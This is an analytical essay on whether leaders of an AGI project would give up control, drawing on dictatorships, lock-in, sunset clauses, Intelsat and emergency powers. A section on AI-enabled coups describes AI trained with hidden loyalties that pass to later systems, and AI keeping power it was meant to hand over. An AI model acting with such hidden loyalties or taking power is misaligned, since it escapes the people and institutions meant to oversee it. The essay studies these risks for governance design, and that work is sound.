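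A ruler can last for decades without being entrenched. Nursultan Nazarbayev was president of Kazakhstan for 29 years and then kept much of his power as chairman of its Security Council. In January 2022, as Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) recount in *After Putin*, his chosen successor used a wave of protests to force him out of that post. A company with the only AGI would have a monopoly, but it might not be entrenched, because the government might still be able to seize its data centres. Path dependence is the looser idea that early events shape later ones, and it doesn't require anyone to be in control. The framers of the American constitution, for example, still influence politics long after the last of them left office.

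*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines "lock-in", a common term in writing on AI, as a large drop in an informed observer's uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. This covers more than entrenchment, since human extinction would be a lock-in with nobody in control. William MacAskill adopts the definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) because defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave would exclude the case he worries about most, in which rulers could change course but never want to. The leaders of an AGI project could always give up power, but their control would be entrenched if nobody could make them do so.

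### What has ended concentrated power so far

The longest-serving dictators most often leave power by dying. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied 181 leaders of authoritarian regimes between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. Among personalist rulers who had held power for at least 20 years, death accounted for 40 percent of exits, protests for 20 percent and civil war for 13 percent.

But a ruler's death rarely ends the regime. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the same two political scientists looked at 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office. The regime was still in power a year later in 87 percent of cases and five years later in 76 percent, compared with 43 and 32 percent when rulers left office in other ways. The dead ruler's supporters want to keep their privileges, so they rally behind someone new. Longer lives might therefore change less than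 one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. But they also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI could remove that source of change by speeding up medicine, or by letting a ruler leave power to an AI trained to think the same way. The second route would require the AI to stay faithful and other powerful people to accept it.

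Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. In Egypt and Tunisia in 2011, the armies resisted calls for a brutal crackdown, while Syria's largely clan-based security services fought for the regime. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that some scholars attribute the difference to how professional the forces were. A ruler with obedient robots would not have to worry about refusals. This would require AI that can fight, guard prisons and keep power stations running, which is much more than writing software.

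AI might also refuse orders. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If such a rule held, it would restore one of the oldest limits on rulers, which is that they need others to carry out their orders. But whoever has the weights can retrain the model to drop the rule faster than anyone could retrain an army.

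Quarrels among insiders used to be the greatest danger to autocrats. Military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than 10 percent of those who lost it in the decade to 2012. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such copies might be a bad choice, because people are partly selfish and each copy could put its own happiness first. If someone could build an AI without personal ambitions, it would serve a ruler better, but the ruler would still have to deal with any human colleagues who could give the AI orders.

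Popular revolts remove fewer autocrats than coups did at their peak, but they are more likely to lead to democracy. Between 1950 and 2012, democracy followed 45 percent of successful revolts and 10 percent of successful coups. AI could help a ruler find and stop the people organising a revolt. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which a loyal AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips that could do roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times the world's output, and there were chips for only a few million such AIs. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 7 percent of 2022 output. Finnveden and colleagues think far lighter surveillance, aimed mainly at stopping people from building rival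 armies or weapons of mass destruction, would probably be enough.

Foreign enemies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. An AGI project could avoid such a defeat by dominating every other country. Alternatively, several regimes could each hold power permanently at home if defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways around them, so lasting safety would probably require military technology to stop changing.

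Long-serving rulers also make mistakes because the people around them are afraid to bring bad news. AI advisers could process much more information than any secret police and forecast further ahead, but they would prevent these mistakes only if they told the ruler unwelcome truths and the ruler listened. An AI trained to please its owner could report bad news even less reliably than a frightened minister.

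### The argument that AGI makes lock-in possible

Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI would allow people to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. Four premises support the claim, and some are much stronger than others.

The argument begins with the premise that people could store values exactly. A written constitution records only a fraction of what its authors thought, so later generations argue about cases the authors never considered. An AI that had discussed thousands of hypothetical cases with the founders could be stored and consulted. Error correction would protect the stored file. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each digit and use the value that most copies share. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong,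 the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time with three copies and about 0.001 percent with five. A fire or an earthquake can destroy all the copies in one building, so the institution would spread them around the world.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), objects that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values still change. Software can last indefinitely too, yet it "consistently rots". Error correction deals well with damaged files, but Hanson also means that a perfectly preserved program can stop working well when everything around it has changed.

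The next premise is that people could build AGI that really pursued the stored goals. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that nobody knew how to do this reliably, but they argue that lock-in needs only an easier version of the task. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, its values would only have to be close to the founders', and a dominant institution could ban competing AI and take its time testing its own. The last point is doubtful for a project that has just won a race, because its leaders would depend on their newest and least familiar system when they had the least time to study it. If the attempt failed, Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI with other goals would end up in charge, so people would lose control permanently.

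An AI that starts with the right goals still has to keep learning, and learning might change those goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose often resetting systems to a state that has passed thorough tests. For important decisions, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and let them compare conclusions. This would catch random changes, but because the copies share the same weaknesses, an argument that misleads one may mislead all of them, and then a majority vote wouldn't help. The institution could respond by avoiding dangerous ideas, if necessary by stopping philosophy or even technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

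The remaining premise is that the institution has no serious competitors, since otherwise it could not safely give up progress. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already dominates the world economically and militarily. Its loyal AIs could outnumber everyone else, and it could survive a volcanic winter on nuclear power. Their main doubt is about computer security, because one flaw might disable a highly centralised system everywhere at once. Hanson questions the assumption of dominance. He writes that a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine, and he has long doubted that a single AI would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. The premise therefore depends on whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is still disputed.

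The argument is convincing about storage and much less so about drift and dominance. But a project's control doesn't have to last a million years to make a promise of handover worthless. If its leaders could be sure of keeping control for 70 years, then at today's life expectancy, few of the adults they made the promise to would live to see the handover.

### How short-term control could become long-term control

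Control can become permanent in stages. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether control becomes permanent depends on how quickly the risk of losing it falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leaders have a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first period. If the risk stays at 10 percent, they have less than an even chance of keeping power for seven periods, and they will eventually lose it. If the risk halves each period, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

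Dictators' careers offer some support for the idea. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders become less likely to remove a dictator the longer he has been in office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count 13 authoritarian leaders who extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009, 12 of whom stayed for at least another decade or died in office. But these leaders were already secure enough to change the rules. Among all leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018, about a third tried to get around the limit, and about half of those failed. Existing institutions can still stop a leader who tries this before his risk of removal has fallen very far.

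### How a small group could use AI to seize power

A project doesn't have to dominate the world to become entrenched in its own country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, take over a state. Past coups needed soldiers and officials to go along with them, and AI could do the work of both. The group might be the leaders of an AI company, the officials in charge of a government project or a head of state. The report describes three sources of danger:

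- **Loyalty to the chiefs.** An organisation replaces its staff with AI that obeys whoever is at the top, even when the orders are illegal. If this happens in an army, the commander no longer has to persuade any officers.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone with access to training makes an AI that appears to serve everyone but secretly serves one person. It could pass the same loyalty on to later systems that it helps to build, including ones the government and armed forces come to rely on.
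- **Exclusive access.** A few people have AI far better than anyone else's and use it for strategy, hacking or weapons development before others know what it can do.

Hidden loyalties are a particular problem for a handover. A model secretly trained to obey the project's leaders would still obey them after the project had formally transferred all its weights to a new authority. The new authority would have to find out what the model was trained to do, as well as check that it had received the model.

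This is a forecast, since nobody has yet carried out such a coup. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and then hand it over to them, with few people checking what it did. If its real goals were different, it could keep the power. That risk should deter careful plotters, but it won't reassure the public, who would lose control whether the plotters or the AI ended up in power.

Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, searching models for hidden loyalties, and giving several separate bodies access to the most powerful systems. These measures restore some of the obstacles that a human army and civil service used to provide. The measures have to be in place early, because a group that already controls the project can cancel them.

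### Which historical causes would still work

Congress could close the wartime price office because the agency depended on Congress for its money and legal authority. A national AGI project would depend on Congress in the same way while it was being built. Once it succeeded, it could sell its AI's work, so a budget cut would hurt it much less. Losing its legal authority might still hurt it, because banks, power companies and chipmakers would have to decide whether to keep serving a project that a court had declared illegal. Their decision would matter as long as people ran those companies and the project needed them.

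The War Production Board was easier to close because the executives on loan to it had jobs to return to. AGI researchers would find other work just as easily, but a project whose AI did the research could continue without them. Their departure would then matter mainly because they could warn outsiders about a hidden loyalty or a broken rule, which helps only while somebody can still act on the warning.

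Pinochet's fellow commanders in Chile were able to refuse him emergency powers because each commanded a separate service. If every system in an AGI project took orders from one office, nobody would have that kind of independent power. A country could create a similar check by giving its courts, legislature and armed forces AI that the project's leaders could not command, but it would have to do this before the project succeeded.

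The Greek dictatorship fell because its senior commanders would not risk a foreign war they expected to lose. Fear of defeat would also press an AGI project with a narrow lead to give up control, but it would have little effect on a project that could defeat any attacker.

Many officers gave up power because they had a career to go back to. This motive doesn't depend on outside pressure, so an AGI project's success would not remove it. The project's leaders would probably be rich and famous enough to live well after giving up control, which raises H, the value of what they would have left. But success could raise V, the value of staying in power, by much more. MacAskill notes in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that rulers who might live indefinitely would have far more to gain from keeping power, and would have superintelligent advisers to tell them how to keep it.

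The historical causes of handover would therefore stop working at different times. Researchers would probably lose their leverage before the suppliers of chips and electricity lost theirs. The project's leaders might still be willing to leave after that, but outsiders could not count on it.

### The danger of handing over too quickly

Outsiders who expect to lose their leverage soon have good reason to demand a permanent settlement now. People would then be writing the rules for a world with superintelligence before anyone had experienced one. MacAskill and Hadshar, in their Forethought note on world government, think haste is also likely if a private company seemed about to build AGI, because its government would probably take over and hurriedly design a national project without involving other countries.

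Even a sensible voting rule could turn out badly. MacAskill and Hadshar want each country in a joint project to have a fixed share of the votes, because AGI could allow populations, including digital citizens, to grow very quickly. Suppose two countries each have 100 million people, and one grows to 900 million. If votes were allocated by population, it would have 90 percent of them and could govern alone. With fixed shares it keeps half, but each of its citizens has a ninth of the voting power of a citizen in the other country. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this tension. Nobody today can know which problem will be worse, or whether digital citizens should vote at all.

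In the past, countries could correct mistakes in their constitutions because constitutions did not last, or because states with better ones overtook them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a world government's constitution might last an extremely long time without competition from other states. MacAskill has described how AGI could enforce such a constitution. Its founders would train an AGI to uphold the text, give it control of the army and police, and keep the original AGI to check whether later versions still upheld the text. This would also preserve any badly drafted clauses.

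MacAskill and Hadshar therefore favour an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. People could use that time to think, with AGI's help. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that a global convention could spend one month writing a constitution and, if it needed longer, adopt a temporary one for a year.

The same question already arises on a small scale with the rules that companies write for their models. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, argues that it is far too early for Anthropic to make the constitution hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft. But if Anthropic can easily amend it to fix mistakes, it can also delete the clause against helping with a power grab. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution resists all changes except those from a few approved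 sources, such as democratic votes. The people who can amend the rules would then be different from the people who run the AI.

Temporary rules could also lead to lock-in. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Jacob Watts observed that a settlement lasting a month, followed by one lasting a year, could also describe a world sliding into lock-in by stages. Hanson similarly objects that any central authority strong enough to hold off competition while humanity reflects could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. An interim council that controlled the only superintelligence could postpone its own end as easily as Mali's junta has.

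## Sunset clauses: authority that expires unless renewed

A sunset clause ends a power or an organisation on a set date or after a set event, unless somebody renews it. American price controls lapsed under such a clause in 1946, although the president wanted to keep them. An interim council in charge of an AGI project could also have an expiry date. Whether the date would bind the council depends largely on how the clause is written.

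### What the clause has to settle

The most important detail is what happens if nobody acts. Under the price control law, the power expired by default, so its supporters had to assemble a majority to keep it. Many supposedly temporary arrangements instead continue until something replaces them, so anyone who likes the current terms can keep them by dragging out the negotiations.

Drafters also have to decide who may renew a power and by what majority. If the holder can renew it alone, the expiry date does little to constrain the holder. If a legislature or a group of partner countries must agree, the holder has to persuade people who may want something in return. With a simple majority, a government that controls its legislature can renew the power at will. If renewal takes 80 percent, just over a fifth of the members can end the power, even when ending it is unwise.

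A fixed expiry date is easy to check, but it is a guess about how long people will need the power. Tying expiry to an event, such as the end of a war, fits the purpose better, but somebody has to certify that the event has happened.

The clause should also specify who gets the assets. When price control lapsed, the agency kept its offices and staff. An AGI project whose legal authority ended would still have the model weights and the chips to run them, unless the clause assigned both to someone else.

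### Two draft treaties with opposite terms

MacAskill's draft treaty for a multinational AGI project, which Forethought published in January 2026, is explicitly interim. The members must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. If necessary, an expert committee decides when the project has reached AGI. If the project reached AGI in 2032, the permanent arrangements would be due in 2037, but if it reached AGI in 2043, the members would have only two years before the 2045 deadline.

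The draft sets no penalty for missing the deadline and does not specify who would run the project afterwards. Presumably the interim rules would continue, which would benefit whoever they favored most. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and amendments would need two-thirds, so it could block any replacement rules that also required two-thirds.

Five years is also a long time in an intelligence explosion. If AGI led to superintelligence within months, the other members might still be negotiating permanent terms long after they had lost their leverage. The 2045 date protects them better, but only if AGI comes late. Waiting would give the members better advice from AGI on the permanent rules, but would leave them less able to insist on following it.

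The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by contrast, would have no expiry date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on large training runs and on research that leads towards superintelligence. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that time it would have to give up or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even after it left, other countries could sabotage or bomb its facilities if it tried to build superintelligence. The members would review the treaty every three years, but it would stay in force if they failed to agree.

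The two treaties need different terms because failing to renew them would have different effects. A project to build AGI is one powerful organisation that is supposed to stop when its authority expires, but every country would be free to build superintelligence once a ban on it lapsed. If the ban needed renewing, the United States or China could end it by withholding consent, and both would know the expiry date years ahead. Each would have reason to stockpile chips beforehand to avoid starting behind, and the other could easily mistake this stockpiling for cheating.

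A permanent ban would require governments to monitor chips and track researchers, and Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could misuse these powers. They intend the ban to last only until the world can develop superintelligence safely. But changing the treaty would take a consensus of its executive council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, so either country could keep the restrictions in place after that. Drafters could instead make the ban permanent and let the monitoring powers expire unless renewed, but nobody could verify compliance with the ban if those powers lapsed.

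The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Countries without nuclear weapons used the occasion to win new commitments on disarmament, but afterward they could no longer threaten to withhold renewal.

A treaty with no end date may not last, either. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles had no end date, yet the United States withdrew in 2019. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

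### How Intelsat replaced its interim rules

MacAskill's model for an interim treaty is the satellite consortium Intelsat. Its members replaced rules that favoured the United States, but this took much longer than planned and needed American consent.

In the early 1960s the United States had a long lead in communications satellites. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1964 they accepted an interim agreement that gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes and ensured its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. Important decisions still needed some allied votes. COMSAT, a private company created under an act of Congress, would manage the satellites.

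The United States promised in return to negotiate permanent rules later. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms then. American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible. They cared most about influencing early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and were willing to give up some later influence in exchange.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required Intelsat's governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the members would try to have new rules in force by 1 January 1970. But the interim agreement would remain in effect until the new rules replaced it, so missing the target had no legal consequence.

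The conference opened in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, who later chaired the American delegation, recalled that its first chairman had thought one meeting would be enough (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, 1985). The talks took 27 months. The new agreement could take effect only after two-thirds of the members, together holding two-thirds of the investment quotas, had approved it. The United States held more than half the quotas, so it could have blocked the agreement by refusing to ratify. The permanent rules came into force on 12 February 1973, more than three years late.

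The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), shows what the United States gave up:

- **Its veto.** No member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the board. Decisions of substance normally needed two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could still block many of them. But all the governors except three could overrule it, however many votes they held.
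- **Management.** COMSAT continued to run the system under a six-year contract, after which Intelsat's own director general took full control.
- **A single system.** The United States had wanted to forbid regional networks. Members could now set them up after consulting Intelsat, whose findings were only recommendations.

The last concession was smaller than it looked, because Europe still depended on American rockets. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, told COMSAT's president in January 1971 that the United States would promise in advance to launch a European regional satellite only if two-thirds of Intelsat's members found the plan acceptable (*Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*). Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a vote if the United States objected that the satellite would seriously harm Intelsat. This leverage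 lasted until Europe had its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

Washburn thought COMSAT accepted the new terms because it saw that change was inevitable. Intelsat grew from 69 to 79 members during the talks, and the American share of traffic was going to fall anyway, so the United States was giving up a position it expected to lose. COMSAT also kept a large contract. An AGI project that expected its lead to grow would have much less reason to give up its position, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States might refuse such a bargain if its dominance were increasing.

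Even the ownership of the satellites was unsettled when the conference began. COMSAT's *Accession, Supersession and Buy-Out Under the Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a draft dated the day before the conference opened, noted that the interim agreement had no provision for how rights and obligations would pass from old members to new ones. The members could settle this late because nobody could copy a satellite or run the global network alone. A member that held the weights of a superintelligent model during similar negotiations could keep a copy and carry on without the others.

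### Emergency powers with time limits

Emergency powers are a harder test of sunset clauses than Intelsat's interim rules, which governed a business, because the holders of emergency powers can say that giving them up would endanger the country.

The Roman Republic let a consul, on the Senate's advice, appoint a dictator to deal with a crisis such as an invasion. The dictator had to step down within six months, or sooner if the task was finished. Roman tradition held that Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, defeated the enemy and resigned after about two weeks. For about three centuries, dictators generally obeyed the limit. They were senators who expected to resume their careers among their peers, and they commanded citizens who wanted to go home after the campaign.

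The Roman dictatorship fell out of use after 202 BC. Sulla revived it in 82 BC, just after capturing Rome with an army that looked to him for land and money. A new law made him dictator with no time limit. He had many of his opponents killed, rewrote the constitution and then resigned, though nobody could have forced him to. Julius Caesar held the office for 11 days in 49 BC and received it again the next year, then for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC. Senators assassinated him a few weeks later. Both men had enough armed support to get the office's six-month limit changed, so neither had to defy it openly.

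The US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act gave the government wider surveillance powers, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly renewed the other two, along with a related power from a 2004 law.

One of the two, section 215, let investigators obtain business records. The government secretly interpreted it as permission to collect the phone records of nearly all Americans. Many members of Congress did not know this when they voted to renew it in 2010 and 2011. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about the programme. The next expiry date gave the programme's opponents a chance to change the law. The powers lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the law that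 restored them the next day ended the agency's bulk collection of phone records. They lapsed again in March 2020, when Congress and President Trump could not agree on an extension.

The expiry dates therefore forced Congress to revisit the subject, but the early renewals were a weak check because legislators lacked the main facts. A legislature deciding whether to renew an AGI project could have the same problem.

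American national emergencies have an even weaker sunset. In 1976, after discovering that emergencies declared as long ago as 1933 were still in force, Congress passed a law that ends each emergency after a year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice and informing Congress. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency during the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

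Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, which the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such congressional vetoes were unconstitutional, so Congress now has to pass a measure that the president can reject. In 2019 it voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed both measures, and neither house had the two-thirds needed to override him. Under this law, a president can keep an emergency power with the support of just over a third of either house.

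### Raising the majority at each renewal

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed that emergency powers expire unless Congress renews them by increasingly large majorities. After a terrorist attack, the president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority in Congress could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly and later ones need 60 percent.

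This makes emergency powers easy to get when people are frightened and the facts are unclear, but hard to keep. A president who wanted a long emergency would have to convince much of the opposition. Because a small minority could end the emergency, the government would have good reason to share evidence and accept limits.

The votes on the PATRIOT Act suggest the rule could make a difference. The House of Representatives passed the original law by 357 votes to 66, or 84 percent, which would have met even the highest threshold. In December 2005 it voted 251 to 174, or 59 percent, for the bill that made most of the expiring provisions permanent. A 60 percent threshold would have narrowly stopped that bill. The renewal of May 2011 got 62 percent in the House and would have failed under a 70 percent threshold. Some members would probably have voted differently under such a rule, so this is only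 a rough test.

Adrian Vermeule, another law professor, criticised Ackerman's scheme in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2011). One difficulty is getting it adopted, since a Congress that has let presidents renew emergencies for decades may not want to restrain them. If Congress did pass it as an ordinary law, a later simple majority could repeal it. The rising thresholds would be safer in a constitution, or in a treaty that no single member could amend.

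The scheme also lets a minority end emergency powers during a real emergency. Suppose an AGI project is guarding dangerous model weights and needs 80 percent of the legislature's votes to continue. Just over a fifth of the legislators could demand unrelated favours for their votes, or let the guards' authority lapse. Drafters could reduce this danger by specifying a safe default. For example, when its authority expired, the project might lose the right to train or use new models but keep the duty to guard the old ones until somebody else took over.

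### When the project holds the only superintelligence

Suppose Ackerman's rule applies to a national AGI project and the next renewal needs 70 percent. On the expiry date, the project holds the only superintelligence. Its leaders tell the legislature that a foreign rival is four months behind and that stopping now would be disastrous. Most of the evidence is secret, and only their own AI can assess the rest.

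The leaders might be right, but the legislators would have no good way to tell, and those who depended on the project for money or protection would not want to find out. The project could also use its AI to work out which arguments or favours would win over each doubtful member. It might get its 70 percent without breaking any rule, and after a few such renewals the expiry date would be a formality.

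An expiry date would still shift the burden of proof. The project's leaders would have to show why it should continue, instead of critics having to show that it was dangerous enough to close. A legislature could refuse renewal simply because the leaders had not provided enough evidence. This helps only if legislators treat missing evidence as a reason to vote no, and it works best if they have independent experts with access to the project's systems.

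An expiry date also makes a breach obvious. If the legislature refuses to renew the project's authority and the project carries on, everyone learns on the same day that its orders are no longer lawful. Power companies, banks, soldiers and the project's own staff can then refuse to cooperate, knowing that others have the same reason to refuse. This raises q, the chance that punishment works, in the earlier inequality. With the invented numbers used there, the leaders gain 60 by breaking their promise and risk a punishment of 80. If the public deadline raises q from 0.6 to 0.8, the expected punishment rises from 48 to 64, so they keep the promise. If the project is already so powerful that the deadline only raises q from 0.05 to 0.1, the expected punishment is 8, so they break it.

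An expiry date would not remove the project's control of the weights or create people able to enforce the law. It could even make matters worse, because a project that expected to lose a renewal vote in two years would know how long it had to become too strong to remove.

Short terms would reduce this danger if they began early. Parliament granted William III his customs revenue only for limited terms, and a legislature could similarly renew an AGI project's authority every few months while the project still needed money and chips. The project would have less time to escape control between votes, and both sides would get used to real votes on whether it should continue.

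Chips that stop working without regular approval would make expiry depend less on the project's obedience. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar option for their ban, in which manufacturers would build locks into all new AI chips and several countries would have to keep approving the chips' use. If one country left the treaty, the others could withhold approval and disable its chips. For an AGI project, a failed renewal would shut down its computers. The locks would have to resist tampering by the project's own AI, and they would be useless once the project could make chips without them.

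## Deciding when the acute risk period is over

The founders of an AGI project could promise to hand over control when the acute risk period ends, rather than on a fixed date. Writers on AI safety use this term for the time when someone could cause a global catastrophe with advanced AI and no reliable safeguard exists. Such a promise needs a trigger, consisting of a defined event and a procedure for certifying that it has happened.

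### The acute risk period and pivotal acts

The phrase comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later drafted the treaty banning superintelligence with no expiry date. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) explained its strategy by starting from a good long-run future and working backwards:

1. Humanity works out what kind of long-run future it wants and brings it about.
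2. Before that, it needs a stable period in which to gain the necessary knowledge and judgement.
3. Before that, the acute risk period has to end, because people who make irreversible decisions under time pressure are likely to make catastrophic mistakes.
4. Ending it requires some technology that reduces the risk.
5. The likeliest way to get this technology soon enough is to use AGI for a small set of scientific and engineering tasks.
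6. The AGI must be aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend. It should have only the abilities the job requires, because each extra ability makes alignment harder.
7. A careful project must have a long enough lead to spend time on safety, and must understand how its system works.
8. Leading developers must therefore choose kinds of AI that people can understand and align.

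MIRI thought that no project at the time met its standards. MIRI's chain has no step where the project gives up control. But MIRI wanted humanity to make the long-run decisions, so the start of the stable period would be the natural time for a handover.

MIRI's researchers use the term "pivotal act" for an action that decisively improves humanity's prospects. They usually mean using AGI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. The standard example, from MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. Delaying dangerous AGI by a few years would count as a pivotal act only if someone had a plan for using those years to make the world safe.

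Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AGI project should not plan to attack its competitors. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. But he denies that this forces the first successful project to attack the others. Long before it has AGI, it could demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. Planning an attack would also make the world more dangerous while the project prepared, because competitors would fear for their safety and race harder, and the project would fill up with people willing to break the law for their idea of the greater good. Critch does want humanity to be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want AGI developers to be in charge of doing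 it.

In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch suggests that many states and companies could each build part of an "AI immune system". For instance, one might design devices that disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse, and others might install them in their own territory. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Critch had conceded in the essay that the coordination would be very difficult, but he had not answered those questions there.

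Yudkowsky is right that a system run by many institutions could also be coercive, but Critch's approach has a large advantage for a handover. If a single project disables its rivals' chips, outsiders have to trust its word on whether any dangerous chips remain. Governments that inspect one another can judge this for themselves, and none of them has to persuade a monopolist to step down.

### Existential security and the vulnerable world

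The philosopher Toby Ord sets a higher standard in *The Precipice* (2020). An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for instance through extinction. Humanity reaches "existential security" when total existential risk is low and stays low. Even a small risk adds up over time unless it keeps falling. If existential risk started at 1 percent a century and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

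Ord's standard makes sense as a goal for civilisation, but it would be a poor trigger for a handover. Someone would have to forecast every existential risk, including natural ones, for the rest of human history. A project that had promised to hand over control once existential security was reached could keep it for centuries without breaking that promise.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if people discovered a technology that made mass destruction easy, such as a way for anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, no global authority can reliably stop states from doing so, and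 people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom distinguishes between closing a vulnerability and stabilising the world. A vulnerability closes when a new defence makes the attack it allows tolerable, or when that attack becomes impossible again. The world is stable but still vulnerable if only policing or global government prevents the attack. An AGI project that monitored every data centre might prevent a catastrophe for many years, but the danger would return if the project dissolved without handing over the monitoring. Years without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence that the project can safely dissolve.

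Stability can also be a reason never to hand over. Bostrom notes that one superpower dominant enough to impose order in an emergency would, in theory, meet his requirement for stability. A project could meet it by becoming entrenched too. Bostrom recognises that a captured world government could end political progress, and he takes no position on whether the benefits outweigh such dangers. Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted Bostrom's premise that technology was making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

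### Four possible tests

A treaty would need something more precise than any of these ideas. One possible test is whether anyone else could build dangerous AI unnoticed. Inspectors would estimate the smallest training run that could produce a dangerous system and check that they could detect a run of that size. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.

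Governments could measure how well inspectors find secret projects by hiding decoy projects from them. If the inspectors found 20 out of 20 decoys, governments could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that inspectors would miss fewer than 14 percent of such projects. Getting that figure below 1 percent would require inspectors to find about 300 out of 300.

The certificate could also go out of date. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at their upper limit more capable over time. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10²⁵ calculations today and that number halves every year. In ten years it would be slightly less than 10²², and nobody would be monitoring runs of that size. Alternatively, the test might never be met, because a suspicious government can always argue that a well-hidden project would leave no evidence.

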